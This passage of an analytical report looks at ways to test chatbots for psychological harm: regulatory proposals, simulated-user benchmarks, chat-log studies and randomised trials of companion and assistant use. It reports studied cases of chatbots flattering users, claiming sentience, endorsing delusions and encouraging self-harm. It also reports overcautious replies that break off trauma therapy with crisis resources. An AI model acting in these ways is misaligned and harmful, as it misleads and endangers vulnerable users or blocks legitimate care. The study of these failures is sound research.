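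| Phase IV and surveillance | Researchers follow thousands of patients, and doctors report adverse events | The company releases the feature in stages, and researchers watch incident reports and medical records |

Phase I, which usually tests drugs on healthy volunteers, is the hardest trial phase to adapt to chatbots. Cheerful people with plenty of friends are the safest volunteers for testing a chatbot's affectionate voice, but they would probably reveal the least about its effects. Cancer researchers have a similar problem, so they start with cancer patients. A chatbot study could also include lonely people early on, if someone phones them regularly and can switch the feature off.

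### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug researchers settle on a dose early and then randomly assign patients to it, whereas chatbot users choose how much to use the chatbot, and someone having a bad month may use it far more. Researchers can partly fix this by randomly assigning time limits, but two people who each talk to a chatbot for an hour may have very different conversations.

A medicine also has an intended use. When an FDA advisory committee discussed AI therapy in November 2025, it considered a hypothetical product for adults aged 22 and over who had major depression and were not in therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that this narrow purpose allowed members to discuss which symptoms to measure and whom to recruit. A general-purpose assistant may help the same person with a spreadsheet and a divorce, so researchers have no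 single group to recruit or outcome to measure.

Merck sold the same rofecoxib from its launch in 1999 until its withdrawal in 2004, so a four-year trial still described the drug on sale. Chatbots change much faster. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that FDA speakers presented one remedy to the committee, a predetermined change control plan. A company submits this plan for review before its product goes on sale, setting out which changes it expects to make and how it will check them. This could work for adding a language, but it is harder to see how it would work for a new model whose manner surprises even its developers. Whyte, writing as head of the American Medical Association in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, argues that such systems need continuing oversight, not just a one-time approval.

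Harm from a chatbot probably depends a great deal on the user's situation. Medicine has the same problem and calls it effect modification. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that an average can hide large differences between types of patient. If a companion chatbot made 10% of its users lonelier by 0.5 SD and the other 90% less lonely by 0.06 SD, the average effect would be almost zero. Doctors can often identify patients at risk from a blood test or medical records, but a chatbot user might be at risk because of a breakup a few days earlier, which is harder to detect.

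Drug regulators have to weigh benefits against harms, and for most medicines both are effects on health. Even these are hard to compare when a drug leads to fewer stomach bleeds but more heart attacks. For a chatbot, a regulator might have to weigh loneliness against a better chemistry grade or an hour saved at work. The FDA has no experience with such comparisons, and it is not obvious that a health regulator should make them.

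Prasad and Makary's defence of relying on a single trial would not help chatbot companies much either. They say the FDA may still want more than one when a treatment works in a vague or nonspecific way, or when the trial measures something short-term or changeable. A chatbot's effect on loneliness after four weeks fits both descriptions. No one has shown that a four-week loneliness score is a reliable surrogate for friendships a year later.

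In some ways chatbots are easier to test than drugs. A company can assign two versions at random without telling users which one they have, and it can undo a bad change overnight.

### Approval and recall for companion chatbots

The fullest proposal based on drug regulation is *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief by Gaia Bernstein (2026), a law professor at Seton Hall University. Bernstein wants companies to show, before they launch a companion chatbot, that it stays within safety guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use, and doesn't displace human relationships.

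Software counts as a medical device in the United States only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Most companion chatbots don't qualify because their makers say they are for companionship or entertainment. Bernstein proposes that regulators consider a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intentions. The FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body could have the power to act, and companies would have to report harms and changes in how people use their products.

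Approval does nothing about companion chatbots already on sale, so Bernstein regards recall as the more urgent tool. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but companies cooperate partly because the regulator could force them to. A chatbot recall would also be simple to carry out, because the company could switch off a harmful feature with a software update, just as carmakers already fix some faults by updating a car's software.

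Bernstein also argues that bills to keep minors away from companion chatbots, which people usually call bans, are really recalls, because a company can bring its product back once it is safe. This argument is only partly convincing. Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a trial found harm from that drug, whereas these bills would cover a whole category whether or not anyone had tested each product. Some would forbid chatbots that simulate companionship for minors at all, so a company could bring its product back to minors only by removing the simulated companionship.

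Bernstein also overstates the evidence of harm. The brief cites OpenAI's research with MIT as finding that heavy use increases loneliness, but the trial could not show this because participants chose how long to talk.

The demand for evidence before launch is stronger, though the third requirement needs a numerical limit on harm. A company can show that any harm its chatbot does to people's relationships is smaller than that limit, but it can't prove that the chatbot has no effect. If the limit were an increase in loneliness of 0.05 SD, a harmless product would need a trial with about 2 × 2.8² / 0.05², or roughly 6,300 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of passing. Measuring loneliness beforehand would reduce that number. A trial of this size is large but feasible, and it would still miss rare emergencies.

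### Two trials for therapy chatbots

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wants the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials before a company can sell an AI psychotherapy chatbot. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), published in the group's newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, suggests comparing the chatbot with a licensed therapist or with medication.

In *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee* in November 2025, Abrams argued on the group's behalf that the FDA should put these products in its highest-risk class by default. Abrams added that nobody should consider them for children with serious mental illness until trials have shown them to be safe and effective in adults, and that even then they might never be suitable for children.

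The case for a comparison group is strong. *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* points out that depression comes and goes by itself, so many patients will improve during a study whatever the chatbot does. Committee members doubted that people on a waiting list, a common and cheap choice, would make a good comparison. They also wanted independent researchers to run long trials.

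The proposal's weakness is that it would cover very little. In September 2026 no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The Public Citizen newsletter describes a consumer guide to 13 companion or wellness chatbots for emotional support, some of which advertised features such as a "free personal AI therapist". If a therapy chatbot needs two trials and a wellness chatbot needs none, a sensible company will market its chatbot as a wellness product. Bernstein's test of impact would close that gap, but it would also cover a vast number of other products.

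The FDA has not yet chosen an approach. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers testing before sale and monitoring afterwards but proposes no policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments.

### Objections

Prasad and Makary put the cost of one pivotal drug trial, the kind that decides approval, at $30 million to $150 million. Chatbot trials should usually cost much less, because nobody has to manufacture pills or run a clinic. Paying 47,000 people $25 each to answer surveys would cost about $1.2 million, plus staff. Bernstein adds that companies already collect data on their users and study their own products. Company logs do record hours of use, but they don't record whether users still see their friends.

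Delay is a more serious objection. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) gives the time needed to bring a product to market as about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. A chatbot tested for nine years would be obsolete by its release. Bernstein replies that a regulator's refusal is rarely final, since more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing problems to fix, and most companies that reapply eventually succeed. This shows that requiring approval is not a permanent ban, but it doesn't make approval any faster. Her better argument is that releasing chatbots without testing them makes every user a test subject.

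As a compromise modeled on accelerated approval, a company could release a feature to some users after a trial of a few months while a longer trial continued. This depends on early results predicting later ones reasonably well, which researchers would have to check.

Delay also keeps a useful product from people it would help. The FDA's advisers thought a therapy chatbot could give people earlier access to care, especially in rural areas. Bernstein's brief notes a study of students who used Replika in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Such reports can't show what would have happened without Replika, but a regulator could hardly ignore them. Recall can also harm users, since some adults have been very distressed when a company changed their chatbot companion's personality. Abrams answers that the FDA's job is to judge whether products are safe and effective, and that promoting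 innovation is a job for others. That is reasonable for a product sold as a treatment for depression, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, because most of what people would lose has nothing to do with health.

American speech law may also be an obstacle. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, and nearly everything a chatbot produces is speech. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for much of what other people post on them. Bernstein thinks her framework would survive both. She writes that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected speech, and that the framework targets a product's design, not the opinions in its output. This may be right for features such as memory or notifications, but it is less certain for flattery or pleading, which consist entirely of words. A rule that requires companies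 to run a study and report the results looks legally safer than one about what a chatbot may say.

Companies could also move abroad. Bernstein wants Apple and Google to remove unapproved companions from their American app stores, and she points out that the government has used payment companies against online gambling. Neither measure would stop a free foreign chatbot that runs in a web browser.

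The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules for medical AI could delay patients' access, discourage investors and let other countries take the lead. It also warns against abrupt lines between risk categories, because companies would design their products to fall just on the side with lighter rules. Companies already do this with the wellness label.

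Heavy requirements might also protect the largest companies from competition. Bernstein says a common safety standard would treat every competitor equally and stop careful companies from losing users to careless ones. But a $5 million trial is a small expense for OpenAI and could put a start-up out of business. Abrams raises a related worry, that an FDA dependent on industry fees may end up serving the big firms, and asks Congress to pay for the relevant staff directly.

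Regulators could reduce the problem by tying the evidence they require to the number of people a product reaches. A start-up with 5,000 adult users might have to do little more than test its chatbot on simulated users and follow up a few hundred real ones. It would need a large randomised trial only when it wanted to reach millions, and by then it would have enough users to run one.

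## Tests on simulated users and analysis of chat logs

In the cheapest test before release, a program plays the part of a user in trouble, and a clinician or another program grades the chatbot's replies. After release, the company can also examine real users' conversations with the chatbot. Neither method measures what happens to people afterwards, which limits how much anyone can conclude about harm.

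### How a simulated user works

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. The test uses 100 invented people, each with an age, a history, a degree of isolation and a level of suicide risk. Ten are at no risk, so the test can also detect a chatbot that treats everyone as at risk. An AI model plays each character in two conversations with the chatbot, each lasting up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model to write more like its character and to leave if the chat wasn't making progress, and many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration.

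Another model, the judge, then grades the conversation. It answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. Narrow questions make the grading more consistent and let developers see which failure led to a bad rating.

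In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version of the test against clinicians' ratings of 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. That is better than in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which reported a judge more lenient than the clinicians. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and agreement on the ratings doesn't show that the conversations were realistic. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and for whether those users showed the intended level of risk.

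VERA-MH tests only the model's text, not pop-up warnings or referrals to human staff, and every conversation starts without memory of earlier ones. It could therefore miss a product's best safeguards and problems that build up over weeks.

Other tests use a fixed script, so the user sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. This is less lifelike but makes models easier to compare. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripts of ten messages each, with characters such as a grieving person and a teenager who wants an AI friend. It repeated each script five times per model and had a judge model score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

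Average empathy scores barely differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but gave slightly less safe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The gaps were much larger in some scripts. When a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, the score for safe advice was 9.68 for GPT-4o and 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

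A company would want to know about both gaps before release, and a test like this is quick enough to find them in time. The finding on empathy is weaker because all three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Users may also have missed something about GPT-4o's manner that the scoring didn't cover.

Scores also depend on the judge's criteria. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a frightening memory. The models scored about 0.91 or higher out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient said. In the most severe scenarios, however, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, partly because they calmed the patient or gave crisis resources in the middle of the exercise.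 The same replies might well score highly on a suicide safety test.

### Whether test scores predict harm

Researchers can make a test more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of chat from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They gave a newer model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. They then went back to the original log for the next message, so the new reply never changed the course of the conversation.

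Longer conversations produced worse replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A test that stops after 20 or 30 messages may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for months.

GPT-4o also did better in the replay than in the original chats. It showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had memory and hidden instructions that the replay lacked, in which case tests understate what real users experience. The researchers had also selected these stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model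 would probably look better anyway. It is therefore fairer to compare newer models with the replayed GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, still a big improvement on 50.3%.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark results with 20,000 real conversations. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the mental health chatbot being assessed. On a published set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for six general-purpose models. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on two other benchmarks, so those tests couldn't distinguish between them.

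The real conversations came from Ash users who had agreed to share their data for research. A separate safety program scans users' messages and shows a crisis banner. The team used an AI judge to find conversations about suicide or self-injury that this program had missed, and clinicians confirmed 80. In 77 of them, Ash had offered crisis resources in its own replies. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was, and later used only the code. Ash recognised the code, which a benchmark would be unlikely to include, but the safety program missed it.

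Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random and found six about suicide or self-injury. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Using the rule of three, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures to do so occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Because nearly all of the 600 were about something else, this figure doesn't show how often Ash fails when suicide or self-injury comes up. Zero failures in six such conversations is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The 77 out of 80 is better evidence, although it covers only cases that the AI judge noticed.

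The study still can't show whether models with worse benchmark scores do more harm to real users, because it has real conversations for only one chatbot. It also counts giving a crisis number as a success, whatever happened to the person next. Some researchers also try to measure the simulated user's state. Suhas and colleagues cite a simulation in which 34.4% of conversations with character chatbots left the simulated user worse off on measures such as a depression questionnaire. That result depends on how well the program playing the user imitates a depressed person's reactions.

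A bad score on these tests is a good reason to delay a release, because it means the chatbot has produced a dangerous reply. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe, and almost no evidence that it won't cause loneliness or the loss of friendships.

### What OpenAI found in its logs

After release, a chatbot has far more conversations than people could read, and users might reasonably object to anyone reading them. Phang and colleagues, who also worked on the randomised trial with MIT, instead ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier used an AI model to answer a question about the conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. They defined heavy users as people who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample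 of voice users.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Signs of emotional use were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The team also put a short survey on the ChatGPT website, and 4,076 people answered, 1,743 of them heavy users. Heavy users and the rest gave broadly similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The team could compare survey answers with classifier results for only about 400 people. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend also had more affectionate conversations with it, which suggests that the classifiers have some validity. The survey wasn't representative, because people chose whether to answer and it appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at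 first available only on phones.

Over three months, signs of emotional use stayed steady or fell in most heavy users' conversations and rose in a small group's. Some of the decline may be a return to normal, since people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives caused the increases.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of all ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this came to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. With 1.2 billion users,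 the same percentages would give 840,000 and 1.8 million.

These numbers measure how many people in trouble a chatbot company is dealing with, but not how many would have been in trouble anyway or whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. OpenAI also warned that its definitions and tools keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable. If the share of users showing signs of psychosis rose to 0.10% after a new model came out, outsiders could not tell whether the users or the detector had changed. The company could avoid this by running the old detector alongside the new one for a few months.

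Detectors also have trouble with risk that emerges slowly. In a later post, OpenAI calls it a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise signals that are subtle, spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who had already come to harm. Users or their families donated the logs, so the Stanford-led team didn't need a company's cooperation. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. One of the users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

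An AI model labelled the messages using 28 categories. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

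The logs have no comparison group. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or agreed too readily, but GPT-4o may have been about as sycophantic with contented users. It is also unclear whether romance prolongs a conversation or people turn romantic when they are already absorbed in one. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy summary by members of the team, recommends that lawmakers ensure that chatbots say clearly that they are not sentient and don't form relationships with users. This may be wise, but the logs can't show that it would have prevented the delusions.

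The logs are more useful as a source of tests. DelusionEval uses conversations from this collection, and a company can now run them on a new model before release. This might protect that model's users, though it doesn't help the people who donated the logs.

### Measuring risk instead of harm

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that companies should stop trying to detect psychological harm in chat logs, because it depends too much on the person and often develops over many conversations. They propose looking instead for risky behaviour in the chatbot's replies, which the company can observe and change.

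They chose eight behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user no matter what, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy.

Their best detector works in two stages. A fast statistical model picks out suspicious replies, and an AI judge then examines only those. On test replies that one person had labelled, 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms on average (a precision of 0.86), and it missed an average of 24% of the replies that contained the behaviour (a recall of 0.76).

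Those figures come from a test set in which the researchers had deliberately included many bad replies. In ordinary use bad replies are much rarer, and precision falls even if the detector works exactly as well as before. If *b* is the share of replies with the behaviour, *r* is recall, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that the detector flags by mistake, then:

precision = *r* × *b* / [*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

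Suppose *f* is 1%. That is a plausible figure, because the detector flagged 1.5% of replies in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT-style conversations. For every million replies, the results would be:

| Share of replies with the behaviour | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 57,000 | 9,250 | 86% |
| 1% | 7,600 | 9,900 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 760 | 9,990 | 7% |

If 1 reply in 1,000 contains the behaviour, a million replies include 1,000 real cases, and the detector finds 760. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless replies, or 9,990. The flagged replies therefore include about 13 false alarms for every real case.

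In the Ash study's random sample of 600 conversations, 1% involved suicide or self-injury. The AI judge correctly cleared 99.2% of the rest, but only 6 of its 11 flags were right. Slingshot had earlier used a more sensitive setting and dropped it because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms.

The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's estimates uncertain. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, those false alarms would make up 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% reported as showing signs of psychosis or mania. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

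Looking for repeated flags should help separate real behaviour from false alarms. In the DelusionEval conversations, a reply was about 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to be flagged for a behaviour if the previous reply had been flagged for it. But false alarms can also repeat. When Akpinar and colleagues tested their detectors on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the AI judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body, apparently because of role-play directions such as a hug written between asterisks. A long role-play would trigger the same false alarm repeatedly.

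False alarms matter less when researchers compare groups than when they try to identify individuals. If a random half of users gets a new voice and the detector makes mistakes equally often in both halves, a higher rate of flags in one half is still evidence of a real difference. The error rates may differ, however, because a new model can phrase harmless things in a way that confuses the detector. People would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each group.

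The eight behaviours are also only a surrogate for harm, chosen partly because they are easy to detect in a single reply. Akpinar and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which patterns predict bad outcomes for users. Until then, a company could lower its risk score by training its chatbot never to say "I miss you", without knowing whether its users were any less lonely.

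## Trials that give people a chatbot or take it away

Researchers can use trials to test whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, which they can't determine from chat logs. A starting trial gives a chatbot to people who weren't using it, and a withdrawal trial takes one away from people who were. A result from one kind of trial may not hold for the other, even in reverse. For example, someone's first three weeks with Replika have little in common with a two-week break from ChatGPT after years of daily use.

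### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Word games are a sensible comparison because they are also solitary, involve typing, and are played in an app that rewards daily use. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

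Among the 155 people who finished the 21 days, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between groups at the end. The social health questionnaire asked how happy people were with their friends, family and community. After one week and after two, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale against about 1.5 for the others, but this difference had gone by day 21. It is unclear whether the temporary difference is worrying, because wanting company might lead someone to see a friend or might just make them feel lonelier.

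Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on the finding that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive ones. But this is a correlation within the Replika group, so it doesn't establish that seeing Replika as humanlike caused those effects. Scores on the social health questionnaire also didn't follow the same pattern.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered another survey. Forty had kept playing the word games, but only 14 had kept using Replika, and 6 of those were still using it when surveyed. This suggests that Replika is not very habit-forming for the average recruit. However, the people most at risk from a companion chatbot are presumably those who keep using it, and the trial had very few of them.

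A three-week trial may also be too short, capturing people as they lose interest and missing the few who become attached. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people liked a chatbot less and less over three weeks. They also describe interviews by Skjuve and colleagues with 28 new Replika users, whose relationships with the chatbot formed gradually over 12 weeks.

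### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first term at university, when old friends are often far away. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to be a warm and supportive friend.

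Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less in return. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else.

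A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students who texted a person exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, which gave them an advantage over Sam. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the results may not apply to people who are.

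Whether Sam is bad for a student depends on what the student would otherwise be doing. Sam did no worse than a one-sentence journal, so a student who would have spent those minutes alone probably lost nothing. A student who talked to Sam instead of texting a classmate would have missed most of that 9%. The trial can't show how often students choose Sam over a classmate in ordinary life, because the researchers decided who texted whom.

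### Fifteen minutes at a time

Chatbots look better in shorter experiments. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 0.25 SD with the chatbot and 0.24 SD with a person, did not change significantly with YouTube, and rose among people who did nothing.

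Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 among the 54 people in the chatbot group and by about 3 points among the 37 in the YouTube group. Chance could easily produce a 4-point gap between groups this small, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot was better than YouTube.

The same team then ran a week-long trial. Of the people who finished, 314 talked to a caring chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only answered a daily question about loneliness. In the chatbot group, loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session, and after sessions it was about 5.5 points lower than in the comparison group.

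The relief seems to have worn off quickly. If the 6-point drop from each session had lasted, average loneliness would have been close to zero by the end of the week. Instead it fell by about a point a day, no faster with the chatbot than among people who only answered the survey. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring.

The comparison also favors the chatbot, because one group had just spent a quarter of an hour in friendly conversation while the other had spent a minute or two on a survey. People who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a kind chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to find. The chatbot group also had a higher dropout rate (23% against 14%), and some of those who left may have disliked the chatbot.

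These experiments don't really contradict the trial with Sam, which also improved students' mood for a while. A chatbot can plausibly make someone feel better for an evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. A company that asked users how they felt straight after a chat would get positive answers whether or not the chatbot made them less lonely over time.

### A year with a maternal health chatbot

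The longest of these trials randomly assigned 400 new and expectant mothers to use Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and babies, or to join a monthly children's book club (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). After a year, the Rosie group's average score was 0.10 points higher (95% confidence interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher) on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. On the PHQ-9, which measures depression from 0 to 27, the Rosie group's average was 0.23 points lower (from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher).

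The trial is better evidence about harm than about benefit. The mothers had few symptoms at the start, with median scores of 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, so Rosie could have lowered those scores only slightly. The scores could have risen a lot, but the intervals make an average increase of more than about a point unlikely.

Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group, but the interval ran from 0.70 to 2.36, so Rosie might have cut such cases by 30% or more than doubled them.

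Mothers who used Rosie more scored 1.63 points higher on anxiety, but worried parents presumably ask more questions. Rosie is also closer to a reference book than to a friend, so we can't learn much about Replika from the result. The researchers began recruiting in October 2023 and published in late 2026, after companies had replaced their 2023 models several times.

Gallagher contrasts Rosie with Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Heinz and colleagues tested on 210 adults, most of whom had serious symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list. These participants had much more room to improve than the mothers did. Therabot's comparison group was also easier to outperform, because people on a waiting list get nothing, whereas the book club offered monthly books and optional staff contact.

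### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues' Stanford-led withdrawal trial screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and enrolled 625 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, 306 of them gave up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 gave them up for one day. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to reduce dropout when people learned which group they were in, and to give everyone some reason to expect an effect.

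A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would show any held on a phone.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group (p = 0.028). The group that gave up AI also met others in person more often, by 0.18 SD, and reported slightly more social support. In daily surveys they reported more interactions than the comparison group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They didn't spend less time working.

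Participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical things, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. If AI was keeping them from other people, it was mainly by answering ordinary questions. In their written comments, 7.7% of the abstainers mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for things they would normally have got from AI. About 42% described little or no change in their social lives, and about as many described an improvement.

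Abstaining had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being. This is slightly odd, since lonely people tend to be unhappier, but it fits with the trial of Sam, where mood improved and loneliness didn't. Mood and loneliness can evidently change independently over a couple of weeks.

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. The difference in loneliness was now 0.16 SD, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit had grown. People who had abstained for two weeks said they were still using AI less than the comparison group, although usage records from 326 participants showed no significant difference. The benefit may therefore last after people return to AI, or it may have persisted only because they were still taking a partial break.

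### Reasons to doubt the result

Participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has gone two weeks without ChatGPT may report a benefit because they feel there ought to have been one. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who wanted to please the researchers would have reported better moods too.

The higher dropout in the comparison group (26% against 14%) is harder to dismiss. Suppose the abstainers who left were much like those who stayed, but loneliness had improved by about 0.4 SD more in the comparison users who left than in those who stayed. Including the missing users would then shift the comparison group's average by 0.26 × 0.4, or about 0.10 SD, and the effect would vanish. A difference of 0.4 SD is large but not absurd. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who had left, but this is only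 partly reassuring.

The payments may have caused some of the imbalance. Abstainers got an $80 bonus for completing two weeks, while the comparison group got $5.71 for one day.

The trial also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would find giving it up unbearable, and probably attracted people who already suspected they should cut down. The result is best applied to people who could easily go without ChatGPT. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have nobody else to talk to might react very differently.

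Of the people assigned to abstain who completed the final survey, 81% stayed off AI for the full two weeks. The others' use of AI would tend to hide an effect. If they got no benefit, the effect on those who stayed off would be closer to 0.12 SD.

The statistical evidence is also thin. The loneliness result's p-value of 0.028 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team tested two main predictions, one about loneliness and one about emotional state. The simplest correction for two tests halves the threshold to 0.025, which the loneliness result would narrowly miss. Zhao and colleagues had preregistered the two as separate hypotheses, which is a reasonable justification for not correcting. OpenAI contributed to participants' pay but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not favor ChatGPT.

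The trial makes it more likely than not that ordinary use of AI assistants slightly reduces people's contact with others. The increase in meetings with other people supports the loneliness result and plausibly explains it. But this is one trial with a small effect, and researchers should repeat it with many more people.

### How many people a trial needs

The formula for averages, such as a loneliness score, is simpler than the one for counting emergencies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a trial needs *n* people in each group:

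*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

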